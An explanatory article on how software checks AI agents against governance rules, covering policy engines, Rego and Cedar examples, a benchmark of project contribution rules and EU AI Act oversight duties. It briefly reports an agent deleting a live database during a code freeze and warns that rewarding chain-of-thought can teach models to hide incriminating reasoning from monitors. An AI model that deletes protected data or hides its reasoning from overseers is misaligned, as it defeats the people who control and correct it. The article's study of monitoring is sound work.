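# Machine enforcement of governance rules in AI agent development pipelines

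## Rules, pipelines and the places where a machine can check

Machine enforcement of governance rules uses software to check whether AI agents and the people who build them follow the laws, policies and guidelines that apply to them, and to stop work or actions that do not comply. Most of these rules exist only as prose. Before an ordinary program can apply one, someone has to decide what the program should read and when it should run so that its result can still affect what happens.

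### Agents and the rules that apply to them

An AI agent is a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a series of actions to complete it, with a language model deciding which actions to take, in what order and how many. This is roughly the definition in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026). The agent acts through tools such as database queries, web requests, email and code execution. Definitions vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed products, included only systems that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own and work from a high-level task without step-by-step instructions. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that agents could already work alone for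 hours, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop.

An agent's trace is the ordered record of its actions. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can produce different traces because the model selects each action anew. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify an agent's behaviour at design time because it has no single behaviour. Some checks therefore can't be done until the agent acts.

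A governance rule is a requirement or prohibition on how people build, release or use an AI system. Some governance rules are law. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for instance, requires that people can oversee "high-risk" systems, broadly those that affect people's safety, rights or access to services. An amending law has postponed the high-risk obligations, so Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and from 2 August 2028 for another. The amending law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

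Other rules bind only those who adopt them. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the agency is now revising, is a voluntary guide to building trustworthiness into the design, development, use and evaluation of AI products. Companies also write policies for their own staff and systems. OpenAI, for example, has a policy against grading a model's written reasoning during training.

Software projects have the most rules and the most specific ones, covering how contributors should format code, write tests and describe their changes. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) collected 823 mandatory, checkable rules from the documentation of twelve open-source projects. Very few rules appeared in more than one project, and some conflicted. For example, Django requires an issue number in the commit message and Flask prohibits one. Eleven of the twelve already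 had rules about contributions made with AI. Some projects address coding agents directly, in a file named AGENTS.md.

### Checkers, gates, policy engines and written instructions

A sentence in a policy often contains several obligations. An atomic rule requires or forbids one behaviour under one condition. A checker is a program that reads evidence about one atomic rule and returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, violated, not applicable or undetermined. "Not applicable" means that the condition never arose. "Undetermined" means that the condition arose but there is too little evidence to decide, and a careful organisation keeps that verdict separate from "satisfied". People or language models can write the checkers, but translating prose into a checker takes skill and can introduce errors.

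A checker can prevent violations only if it runs at a gate, a point that the work or action must pass and where a check can stop it. The same checker can also run afterwards, as an audit, to find violations that have already happened. A check at a gate can err by letting a violation through, called a miss, or by stopping a compliant action, called a false block.

Organisations that apply many rules to many requests often use a policy engine, which is software that evaluates a request against machine-readable rules and returns a decision such as allow or deny. The engine usually does not enforce the decision itself. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Banks et al., 2025) builds its design around this separation. Somebody who wants to train on a protected dataset first gathers the evidence that the dataset's policy requires, such as signatures from the data's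 owners. The policy engine verifies the evidence and issues an approval. A separate "guardian", the environment that holds the dataset, permits the operation only if it is shown that approval. The guardian does not have to be reconfigured when the policy changes.

A written instruction is a rule that the agent receives as text, in its prompt or in a file it can read, and may or may not follow. Telling an agent never to email customer data without approval makes such an email less likely, but Kaptein and colleagues point out that no mechanism prevents the email if the agent goes ahead. Removing the agent's permission to send email does prevent it, but also blocks every harmless email. In tests by Dang and colleagues, coding agents violated 43.1% of the project rules that applied to their work.

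### The stages of the pipeline

The pipeline is the sequence of stages from training a model or writing code, through testing and release, to live operation. The term covers two processes that increasingly overlap. In one, a developer trains a model, connects it to tools and releases the result as an agent. The other is ordinary software production, where agents now do much of the work. In both, evidence accumulates at certain stages, and there are points where somebody can refuse to continue.

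During training, a developer adjusts a model by running it on data and, in reinforcement learning, by rewarding some of its outputs over others. The evidence a machine can check includes the configuration of the run, the origin of the data and the code that computes the reward. A gate at this stage can block access to a dataset or prevent the start of a run whose configuration breaks a rule. It is important to catch a forbidden configuration before the run, because afterwards the developer has a trained model and must decide whether to keep it.

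The next stage is the code change, in which a programmer or coding agent saves edits as a commit, with a message describing them, and then asks the project to merge them into its shared code. A checker can read each edited line, the commit message, the description of the merge request and the test results. If an agent did the work, its trace may also be available. In the runs that Dang and colleagues audited, 50.3% of violations, such as running the tests in the wrong way, happened before the agent packaged its final commit and could be detected only from the trace.

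The merge is the gate, since the project can refuse it. Refusing a merge keeps bad code out of the shared version but doesn't prevent or undo what the agent did before then. Dang and colleagues cite an incident in which an agent deleted a live database during a declared code freeze. A merge gate can't stop a command like that because the command never passes through it.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations build responsible-AI requirements into the release process, which puts a model or program into use. A policy engine compares the rules with evidence such as validation results, training configurations, records of where data came from and a "bill of materials" listing the software's components. If the model misses a safety threshold or lacks a verifiable origin, the pipeline blocks the update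 from reaching production. It is harder to tell from these studies how often such gates work as intended, because many propose an architecture or a prototype and fewer test one under realistic production conditions.

In live operation, a gate can check each tool call after the model chooses it and before it runs. The evidence is which agent is making the call, which tool it is calling, with what arguments and at what time. The gate can allow the call, deny it or hold it for a person's approval, and can log the decision. Such a gate is not standard, so an organisation has to add it. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* explains that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used interface between agents and tools, handles discovering and calling tools but has no built-in point for evaluating a policy before a call runs.

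The violations a live gate can stop also depend on how much of the trace it examines. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Each step is harmless by itself, so a gate that examines one call at a time will pass both, even though together they suggest a leak.

### How policy as code reached AI

The tools for most of this come from cloud administration. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* recounts that around ten years ago, administrators stopped configuring servers by hand and began describing the configuration they wanted in files, which they kept under version control and applied automatically. This practice, called infrastructure as code, also meant that a mistake in one file could damage many machines at once.

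In response, administrators adopted policy as code, writing the limits on those files as code too and testing, reviewing and versioning them like any other program. HashiCorp, a maker of such automation tools, announced a policy-as-code product called Sentinel in September 2017. HashiCorp's Terraform software first shows a plan of the changes it will make and then applies them, and Sentinel added a check between the two steps. A rule could be "advisory", producing only a warning; "soft-mandatory", which somebody with sufficient permission could override, leaving a record; or "hard-mandatory", which nobody could override.

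The best-known open tool of this sort is Open Policy Agent, or OPA. Its creators at the company Styra date the project to 2016 in Cloud Native Now's *Why Styra Open Sourced OPA*. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a non-profit that hosts cloud software projects, accepted it in April 2018 and declared it mature in February 2021, by which time Goldman Sachs, Netflix and T-Mobile were running it in production. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Open Policy Agent Graduation* (2021) names controlling access to programming interfaces and authorising configurations as two leading uses. An example of the second is deciding whether Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, should accept a requested change.

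The documentation of Open Policy Agent (OPA) gives an example of a company with two rules. No server may offer the outdated telnet protocol, and no server reachable from the internet may offer unencrypted http. The input is a structured list of servers, ports and networks. To check the telnet rule, OPA looks through each server's protocols, and it finds one offender. To check the http rule, it has to combine several entries in the list. One server offers http and uses port p2, and p2 belongs to net3, a network the list marks as public. OPA therefore adds that server to the set of violations. The final rule allows the configuration only if this set is empty, so OPA refuses it, and the software that queried OPA must then enforce the refusal. OPA checks only the list, not the servers themselves, so if the list wrongly marked net3 as private, OPA would not flag the http server, even though its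 logic was correct.

OPA accepts any structured input, so moving it from servers to agents required little change to the engine. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, in public preview as of April 2026, checks each tool call before it runs against rules written in Rego, OPA's language, or in one of two alternative formats. Microsoft notes that the toolkit does not yet connect calls in a sequence when each is permissible on its own. A package for the AI SDK, a software kit for building agents, moves tool-call approval out of the agent's own code and into OPA rules, which a team can then review and test separately, according to AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals*.

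Existing policy languages fit AI agents imperfectly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that a classical access policy combines facts about the user, the device and the resource, but has no field for the action. That gap is fairly easy to fill, and the paper adds the missing fields. *The Missing Layer* (2026) raises a deeper difficulty, that policy languages from the security tradition do not naturally express concerns such as when a model should refuse a request. Adding a field for such a concern does not help much if nobody can say what value it should hold.

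### Five sample rules

Five rules, in rising order of difficulty, show how much the demands on a checker can vary.

| Rule | Requirement | Typical origin | Main stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit rule | The summary line of a commit has at most 71 characters | Project guideline | Code change and merge |
| Transfer rule | The total that an agent sends to any one recipient in a day stays within a cap | Company policy | Live operation |
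| Personal-data rule | An agent does not email personal data to unapproved recipients | Company policy or law | Live operation |
| Reasoning rule | Nobody computes training reward from a model's written reasoning | AI developer's policy | Training |
| Oversight rule | People can oversee the system effectively | Law | Release and live operation |

The commit rule, that the first line of a commit message should be "71 characters or less", comes from the contributor guidelines of SymPy, a mathematics library. To check it, a machine has to detect each commit the agent makes and count the characters in that line. Dang and colleagues give a 41-character line as an example of a pass and a 93-character line as an example of a violation. The rule does not apply if the agent made no commit.

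To enforce the transfer rule, a machine has to observe the amount, recipient and time of the proposed payment, and every earlier payment to that recipient on the same day. If the cap is €1,000, a payment of €400 complies when it is the first of the day but breaks the rule when the agent has already sent that recipient €700. The machine therefore needs to keep a running total and recognise when two account numbers belong to the same recipient.

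A machine checking the personal-data rule needs the address on each outgoing email, the current list of approved recipients, and the contents of the message and its attachments. It must then determine whether those contents include personal data. EU data-protection law defines personal data as any information relating to "an identified or identifiable natural person", which includes names, identification numbers and location data as well as details of someone's health, finances or social identity. A pattern-matching program can spot an identity number. To recognise a customer from a paraphrase of her complaint, a machine may also have to check which records the agent read earlier in the trace.

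The evidence for the reasoning rule lies inside the developer's training system. Many models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT), before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. If the reward depends on that text, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader and omits anything incriminating. To check compliance, a machine has to observe what text each grader receives and whether the grader's score feeds into the reward.

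Developers can break this rule by accident. Redwood Research, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, describes training runs at OpenAI in which language-model graders had access to the reasoning of the models in training. OpenAI found the problem by building an automatic detector and running it on past runs. Redwood Research adds that a similar accident at Anthropic exposed the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for three of its models.

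Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. A machine can check parts of this from the system itself, such as whether it has a stop button that brings it to a safe halt, whether an overseer can reverse an output, and how often anyone has done so. But the Act also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. To check those requirements, a machine would also have to observe the overseers and find some sign of what they understand.

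## Turning a written rule into an executable check

The commit rule is the easiest of the five sample rules to check, but before a program can apply it, someone has to find the sentence in SymPy's documentation, decide whether it is binding and work out which commits it covers. Dang and colleagues did this for hundreds of rules when they built SWE-CC, a benchmark that measures whether coding agents follow the contribution rules of real software projects.

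### Finding the rules and splitting them

Dang and colleagues assigned each of the twelve projects to a separate agent running Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, and gave it a written procedure. Each agent started at the project's page for contributors and followed the links from there, listing every page that might bind a contributor. The procedure prohibited judging a page by its title or by prior knowledge of the project.

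A script collected the files that no page links to, such as the template that pre-fills a merge request. It took the raw text because templates often contain instructions in comments that are hidden when the page is displayed. Without those comments, a rule can appear to mean the opposite of what was intended. One of the researchers approved the list of sources before the agent extracted anything from them.

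The agent then split the text into atomic rules. It stored each rule's original sentence word for word, along with its location and any nearby text that granted an exception. That nearby text can determine whether a rule is binding when the sentence alone does not. For example, Django and SymPy limit commit messages to 72 and 71 characters respectively. Dang and colleagues classed Django's limit as advice because its documentation allows contributors to deviate, and SymPy's as a requirement because its documentation does not.

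A researcher compared every extracted rule with its source, paying most attention to quotations that began mid-sentence, because the missing clause often limits when the rule applies.

### What the filters removed

This produced 1,759 atomic rules. For each one, the agent recorded what a checker would have to open to decide whether the rule was broken, and what would count as a violation. If the agent could not describe a violation without a word such as "reasonably" or "appropriate", it classed the rule as subjective and dropped it. After this and the other tests of scope, 989 rules remained, all about files or behaviour that a checker could inspect. Dang and colleagues then removed 166 recommendations and compiled the remaining 823 rules into checkers. For 684 of these, the checker reads only the final files or the commit message. Another 66 need a comparison of the code before and after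 the change, and 73 need a record of what the agent did.

The benchmark has checkers for 823 of 1,759 project rules, but this 47% is not the share a machine can check, because the filters also removed duplicates, rules for the project's administrators, and rules that depend on outside facts, such as whether this is someone's first contribution. Other rules dropped out because the benchmark's simulated merge request has no reviewers or discussion. A project checking its own merge requests would have that evidence. It could also write checkers for the 166 recommendations and have them issue warnings. However, many of the 823 checkers only approximate their rule.

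### The commit rule as a program

SymPy's sentence is "Keep the first line 71 characters or less." The atomic rule has the condition that the agent creates a commit, and the required behaviour that the summary line has at most 71 characters. In SWE-CC, the condition becomes a precondition, which selects the things to be judged, and the required behaviour becomes a postcondition, which judges each of them. In simplified form:

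```
precondition(run):
    return every commit the agent made

postcondition(commit):
    if the commit message is missing:
        return UNDETERMINED
    summary = first line of the commit message
    if number of characters in summary <= 71:
        return SATISFIED
    return VIOLATED

check(run):
    commits = precondition(run)
    if commits is empty:
        return NOT APPLICABLE
    return postcondition(commit) for each commit
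```

Suppose an agent commits a bug fix with the summary "Fix wrong sign in series expansion of tan". The precondition selects the commit, the postcondition counts 41 characters, and the verdict is "satisfied". If the summary is instead "Fix wrong sign in series expansion of tan and add a regression test for the first seven terms", the count is 93 and the verdict is "violated". If the agent never commits its work, the precondition selects nothing and the rule does not apply.

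The precondition has to select the situation in which the rule applies, but it is easy to select the violation instead. Dang and colleagues' guide for their checkers gives the example of a ban on force-pushing, which means overwriting a project's shared history. The precondition should select every push, and the postcondition should then check for the force option. A precondition that selected only force-pushes would find every violation but could never record a correct push.

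A checker can decide the commit rule exactly by counting characters, but only 294 of the 823 checkers are exact. The other 529 test for some visible sign of what the rule requires. Django, for example, requires the summary line to be in the past tense, whereas most projects call for the imperative. The checker accepts a leading verb if it ends in "-ed" or appears on a list of 118 irregular forms such as "made" and "wrote". On 3,661 commits by agents, its results matched a human reader's 99.6% of the time. Most of the errors came from summaries that began with Django's standard prefix "Fixed", followed by a ticket number, and continued in the imperative. Few approximate checkers have been tested on a sample this large.

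### Testing the checkers and reviewing them

Each checker comes with small invented cases. For 767 of the 823 checkers, at least one case satisfies the rule, one violates it, and one falls outside it. The commit rule, for example, needs a short summary, a long one, and a run without a commit. Some of the other checkers can't have all three kinds of case, because the benchmark never provides the evidence for a definite verdict. The agent revised any checker that returned the wrong verdict on a case.

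These tests show that the code does what its author intended, but if the author misread the rule, the code and the tests will share the mistake. Dang and colleagues therefore gave 150 checkers to two people with professional software engineering experience who had not worked on them. Each reviewer compared the code with the original sentence, examined the precondition and postcondition, ran the cases, and accepted or rejected the checker without seeing the other's answers.

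On average the reviewers accepted 87.2% of the checkers, after weighting to correct for the deliberate over-sampling of small projects. They gave the same verdict on 141 of the 150, or 94.0%. That figure is flattering, because two people who both accept nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. One reviewer accepted 135 checkers and the other 128, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 78.3% of them:

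κ = (0.940 − 0.783) / (1 − 0.783) ≈ 0.72

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. By the usual convention, 0.72 is substantial agreement. However, the reviewers do not maintain these projects, and a maintainer might read some of the rules differently.

If 12.8% of the checkers are wrong, the benchmark contains about 105 faulty ones, and Dang and colleagues released it without correcting those that the reviewers rejected. The most common fault was a precondition that selected too much. At a merge gate, such a checker applies a rule to work that the rule doesn't cover, and so produces false blocks. When a precondition selects too little, the checker returns "not applicable" for work that breaks the rule, and nobody sees an error. Adeniyi (2026) gives an example in *How to Govern AI-Generated Infrastructure with Policy as Code and OPA*, where the obvious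 first version of a policy missed five of the nine violations in a real repository.

### The same rule in a policy language

The SWE-CC checkers are ordinary Python programs. An organisation that already runs a policy engine would more likely write the rule in a policy language, a notation designed for stating conditions and decisions. In Rego, the language of OPA, the commit rule could look like this:

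```rego
package contributions

deny contains commit.id if {
    some commit in input.commits
    count(commit.summary) > 71
}
```

The input is a list of commits, each with an identifier and a summary line. OPA adds a commit's identifier to a set called `deny` if the commit makes every line between the braces true. The 41-character summary leaves the set empty, but the 93-character summary adds one identifier, so the merge gate should refuse the change.

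This version is shorter than the pseudocode, but it has lost two of the four verdicts. The `deny` set is empty when every summary is short enough and also when there are no commits at all. It can even be empty when evidence is missing. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains that any expression referring to an undefined value is itself undefined, and a rule that depends on one produces no result. If the software that prepares the input leaves out a summary, OPA will not flag that commit. A second rule can catch this case:

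```rego
undetermined contains commit.id if {
    some commit in input.commits
    not commit.summary
}
```

The gate then has to hold the change if either set has anything in it.

Among other policy languages, Kassem and colleagues mention XACML, an older standard for access control, and ODRL, which lets the owner of a dataset state what others may do with it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, controls agents' tool calls with Cedar, a policy language for specifying what each user may and may not do.

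### What a machine-readable rule has to record

Code like this is enough to run a check, but an organisation also needs to know where the rule came from, who may grant an exception and which version was in force on a given day. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes keeping this information in one structured file that accompanies each deployed agent. The table compares the contents of such a file with what an organisation would record for the commit rule.

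| What to record | Commit rule | Policy Card |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contributions to SymPy | The application, the people concerned and the jurisdictions |
| Condition | The agent creates a commit | Who is doing what to which resource, and under what circumstances |
| Exception | None stated | Who approved it, why, and how long it lasts |
| Evidence | The commit message | The data fields that the system must log for each decision |
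| Source | The quoted sentence and its address | References to the laws or policies behind the rules |
| Version | The version of SymPy's documentation | A version number, with dates of validity |

Each rule in a Policy Card also has an effect, which is to allow the action, deny it or escalate it to a person. Mavračić's main example is a bank's payments agent in the United Kingdom. One rule allows a payment of up to £2,000 if the customer has passed an identity check, the recipient is not new and the risk score is below 0.70, among other conditions. Another rule escalates payments with a higher risk score and payments of £1,000 or more to new recipients. A third denies payments to anyone on a sanctions list.

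An accompanying program validates each card. It rejects a card that expires before it takes effect, for instance, or one with a rule that relies on evidence the system does not log. These checks concern the card's form, and a well-formed card can still have gaps or conflicts. An otherwise unremarkable payment of £500 to a new recipient matches none of the three rules that Mavračić prints. If the customer's location looks wrong, a small payment to a known recipient can match both the rule that allows it and the rule that escalates it. Unless other rules in the card settle such cases, the programmer who connects the card to the payment system will have to decide them, perhaps without realising that these are policy decisions.

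### What gets lost in translation

Language models now do much of the translating, and the typical failure is a rule that runs but has lost part of its meaning. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) asked Claude to translate 372 statements about access to data into Rego, using a single prompt for each. The model produced code for only 77, and all 77 programs compiled. Five of the statements restricted people to records they owned, and the code for three of them omitted that restriction. Four of nine restrictions based on status, such as "pending", were also lost. Five of eight prohibitions came out without a working deny rule. Because the engine refuses access by default, that last error can go unnoticed until somebody adds another rule that grants the access.

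Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy then had the model extract the parts of each statement before writing code, and added a program that searched the original wording for signs of ownership or status. This version kept all fourteen restrictions. The samples are small, and the program looked for exactly the two kinds of restriction that the test counted, so it's unclear how well the method would preserve others, such as "during business hours".

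In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) have the model fill in a fixed form for each sentence, stating who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. An ordinary program, rather than the model, turns the form into a policy. Another program then writes each rule back into English, and a separate call to the model judges whether the original sentence states that rule.

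The researchers, with some help from a language model, found errors in 31 of 714 sentences. In 18 of these, the form recorded a permission or duty merely as one thing belonging to another. In seven it gave a duty the wrong trigger, and in four it dropped a condition. The comparison with the original flagged about a tenth of the sentences for human review, including 26 of the 31 with errors. Tests of a policy's structure are much weaker. When researchers widened 120 permissions, for example from a patient's identifier to the whole patient record, such tests caught only 9.2% of these changes.

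A correct translation can still lose a condition if the policy engine cannot evaluate it. Habib and colleagues loaded their policies into a NIST engine that cannot check conditions such as "after registration closes", so 98 of 715 permissions applied at all times. They recommend leaving conditional permissions out of the engine, so that it refuses those requests, and having the application check the conditions. Until somebody builds that check, the engine will also refuse requests that meet the conditions.

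### Rules that contradict each other

Two correctly translated rules can still conflict. When two statements in the same project imposed the same obligation with different strictness, Dang and colleagues kept the stricter one, since an agent that satisfies it satisfies both. This does not work for rules that contradict each other, such as the Django and Flask rules on issue numbers. Those rules belong to different projects, so labeling each checker with its project and running only the ones that apply avoids the conflict.

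Cedar resolves conflicts between rules by a fixed order of precedence. According to AWS, Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it. The engine therefore always reaches a decision, but it may not be the one anybody wanted. A permission can remain in the policy for years without effect because a prohibition overrides it. AWS offers an analysis tool that finds such permissions, as well as conditions that can never be true.

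Tools of this kind can use an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"). Such a solver takes a set of logical and arithmetic statements and either finds values that make them all true or proves that no such values exist, as *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) explains. Suppose that a company has the transfer rule with a cap of €1,000, and also a rule that its agent must pay every invoice in full on the day it falls due. In the solver's notation, with one invoice due that day, the two rules are:

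```
(declare-const due Real)     ; amount of the invoice
(declare-const paid Real)    ; total sent to the supplier that day
(assert (<= paid 1000))      ; transfer rule
(assert (>= paid due))       ; invoice rule
(check-sat)                  ; result: sat
(push 1)
(assert (= due 1500))
(check-sat)                  ; result: unsat
(pop 1)
```

The first result, "sat", means only that the agent can sometimes obey both rules, for example by paying a €400 invoice in full. The next lines temporarily add an invoice of €1,500. The payment would now have to be at least €1,500 and at most €1,000, so the solver returns "unsat", which means that the agent will break a rule whatever it does that day.

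Nobody has to guess the figure of €1,500. The solver can search for an invoice amount that makes every possible payment break one of the rules:

∃ due ∀ paid: (paid > 1000) or (paid < due)

The solver can return any amount above €1,000 as a concrete example of the conflict. *MANTRA* (2026) uses a similar search to build tests for agents. It has two formal descriptions of how an agent should use its tools, and the solver looks for a sequence of actions that complies with one and breaks the other.

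The choice of solver matters for rules about time. *Sort-Stratified Semantics for Temporal Conflict Detection in ODRL Policies* (2026) reports that the SMT solvers Z3 and cvc5 settled all 72 test problems, while the theorem prover Vampire failed on ten problems involving recurring periods or whole sequences of events.

Once a solver has found a contradiction, someone still has to decide which rule to relax. *EnRealWorld* (2026) describes a system in which agents build virtual worlds. In one example, a passage must be at least 0.90 metres wide, but an estimate from an image puts it at no more than 0.80 metres. This conflict is easy to resolve because the system can discard the estimate and measure again. The company with the unpaid invoice, however, has to choose between two of its own policies. It might raise the cap, allow payment in instalments or require a person to approve large invoices.

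Each new rule can conflict with any of the old ones, so the analysis has to cover the whole set every time. AWS's *Policy create and update* describes a service that does this whenever somebody adds or changes a rule for an agent. A related AWS service uses a language model to draft Cedar rules from prose, then uses a solver to find rules that permit everything, forbid everything or can never apply, which are usually signs of a bad translation. The solver will not detect a plausible rule with the wrong cap. It can also miss a real conflict if the translators chose different names for the same thing. If the transfer rule caps payments to a "recipient" and the invoice rule requires payment to a "supplier", the solver treats the two amounts as unrelated and finds no contradiction.

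## Which rules a machine can check and which it cannot

Some rules cannot be translated faithfully into a program. A program can check a rule faithfully only if three conditions hold. The program must be able to read a record of the fact that decides compliance. People who know that fact must agree on whether it means the rule was followed. And the rule must apply to somebody whose conduct the pipeline records.

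SymPy's commit rule meets all three. The summary line is in the commit, nobody can dispute whether it has more than 71 characters, and the rule binds whoever submitted the commit. The oversight rule does not clearly meet any of them.

### How rules fail the conditions

Evaluative words such as "appropriate" are the most familiar obstacle to machine checking. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents that govern nine AI coding tools. OpenAI's terms, for example, tell users to check output for accuracy and appropriateness, "including using human review as appropriate". A log can show whether a person reviewed a piece of code, but two careful engineers reading the same log could still disagree about whether that code needed a review. More data would not help, because they disagree about the standard. Their company could require a reviewer for every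 change to the login system, which a machine can check, but that would be the company's own rule and might be stricter or laxer than OpenAI's.

Machine checks fail on rules about purpose for a different reason. US health-privacy law prohibits health insurers from using genetic information for underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms). An insurer's agent might open a genetic test result to pay the bill for the test or to set the price of a policy, and both leave the same entry in the access log. The insurer can make the agent declare a purpose with each request and have a machine check it against a list, but the machine can't tell whether the declaration is true.

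Some facts never enter the pipeline. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that uses rules written in Rego to check compliance with the EU AI Act before a model's release. For the provision on written agreements between an AI provider and its suppliers, the system covers only the terms a machine can check and leaves the finer points of the contract to people.

Other facts do not exist yet when the release gate runs. Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but a recruitment system's unfair treatment of some applicants may become visible only after months of hiring. The gate can test for warning signs and a later audit can examine the outcomes, but the release decision has to be made before that audit.

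Finally, a rule may bind someone whose conduct the pipeline does not record. Treude found that providers of coding tools consistently place responsibility for correctness and legal compliance on their users. GitHub's terms for its Copilot assistant, for instance, require users to ensure that the suggestions they accept do not infringe other people's intellectual property or privacy. GitHub's release process does not record what a user later does with the code, but the user's employer may record it at its merge gate. One organisation may therefore be able to check part of a duty that another cannot.

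A single clause can depend both on facts a machine can check and on facts it cannot. OpenAI agrees to cover business customers against certain legal claims over output, but not if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features. The configuration shows whether a customer disabled a filter, but there may be no record of an employee reading a warning and ignoring it.

### Counting the testable rules in real policies

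*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct estimate of how many rules a machine could check. Its system, Policy→Tests, turns policy documents into atomic rules and labels each one as testable or not. The paper applies the system to Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act, parts of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI, and the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

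The system first splits a document into paragraphs. Datla and colleagues also tried single sentences, which lost the qualifications around them, and overlapping groups of sentences, which produced duplicates. An ordinary program then finds passages that probably contain an obligation, using cues such as words of duty, deadlines and exceptions. A language model converts each passage into atomic rules with fixed fields for who is bound, what they must do, the conditions and the exceptions. Another model call checks for missing or conflicting fields, and a further call repairs them with as few edits as possible. Optional checks use a solver to find contradictions and test whether slightly rewording the source changes the extracted rule.

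Next, the system merges duplicates. For example, it extracted two rules from Article 10 of the AI Act, one requiring providers to document why other data would not suffice for detecting bias, and another requiring their records to explain why alternatives would not work. It treated these as one obligation.

A language model then decides whether each remaining rule has an objective pass-or-fail test and what evidence that test would use. It chooses from eight evidence channels: the system's inputs and outputs, logs, configuration, automated tests in the software pipeline, datasets, the code repository, access permissions, and attestations. An attestation is a person's formal statement that something is true. A machine can confirm that the statement exists but not that it is true, so calling a rule "testable" when it depends on an attestation overstates what the machine can check.

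| Document | Distinct rules | Share testable | Rules testable from inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8 to 15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 |
| NIST framework | 117 | 43.6% | 7 |
| Microsoft standard | 140 | 75.0% | 7 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 77 | 85.7% | 31 |
| All rules | 427 | 58.8% | 50 |

The total includes 42 rules from a fifth source that the published results do not list separately. The share is about 62% for the four named documents alone.

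HIPAA ranks highest, and many of its rules concern a specific act, such as disclosing a patient's record. The articles of the AI Act mostly concern how a provider manages risk, data and oversight. A checker cannot test any of their 51 rules by prompting the system and reading its answer, and needs the provider's internal records instead.

The percentages are rough because a language model assigned the labels, and its accuracy against human labels was only 0.55 on the EU text, compared with 0.71 to 0.76 on the other three. For every document, that accuracy equals the share of human-selected passages in which the system found any rule, so the low EU score may come from missed clauses rather than wrong labels. In either case, the 33.3% describes an incomplete set of rules. The human annotators agreed fairly well about which rules were testable, with a kappa of 0.76.

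Datla and colleagues also compared the contents of the extracted fields with those written by people. The average similarity was between 0.24 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the rules align closely with human work. Recurring errors included dropping qualifications and confusing "may", "should" and "shall". Confusing these words can lead a gate to block a release for not following advice.

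Processing all four documents cost about $20, and none took more than about three hours. Datla and colleagues estimate that an experienced annotator would need 4.3 to 6.8 hours for the EU rules alone.

They then tested whether such rules change what an agent does. They built three HIPAA rules into NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA software that can check a model's answer before the user receives it. The rules were to use health information only as permitted, not to use genetic information for underwriting, and to disclose any payment for marketing. The same assistant answered 60 prompts with and without the guardrails. Twenty prompts were plain requests, 20 were "obfuscated" to disguise what they asked for, and 20 were "compositional", combining several elements. A language model judged the answers.

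Without guardrails, the assistant broke a rule in 2% of cases on the plain prompts, 58% on the obfuscated ones and 42% on the compositional ones, or 34% overall. With guardrails, the rates were 0%, 8% and 6%, or 5% overall. These rates must be averages over several verdicts per prompt, since one violation in 20 prompts would be 5%. The experiment did not measure false blocks, so the guardrails may also have stopped many permissible answers. All three rules came from the group that can be tested on outputs, which includes no rule from the EU text.

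### The oversight rule, part by part

The oversight rule comes from Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but Articles 12 and 26 contain duties that support it. The European Commission's *Article 12*, part of its online edition of the Act, requires that the system allow automatic logging. This duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign an overseer and keep the logs. Because the duties are split between provider and deployer, no single pipeline is likely to hold all the evidence.

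| Requirement | Article | What a machine can verify | What remains for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stop control exists | 14(4)(e) | The control halts the system in a test | Whether the system halts in a safe state |
| The system logs events | 12, 26(6) | Logs exist and the deployer keeps them for six months | Whether the logs suffice and six months is long enough |
| An overseer is assigned | 26(2) | A register names a person who has completed training and has permission to intervene | Whether that person is competent and has enough support |
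| Oversight is effective | 14(1) | Some signs that it is not | Whether it is |

A program can check only part of each of the first three requirements. For example, deployers must keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and for at least six months. A program can enforce the six-month minimum but can't judge what period is appropriate, so a company that relies on it alone may delete logs that it should have kept for two years.

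The same thing happens when an organisation assigns an overseer. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, the privacy professionals' association IAPP reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A checker that looked only for a name would also accept the chart.

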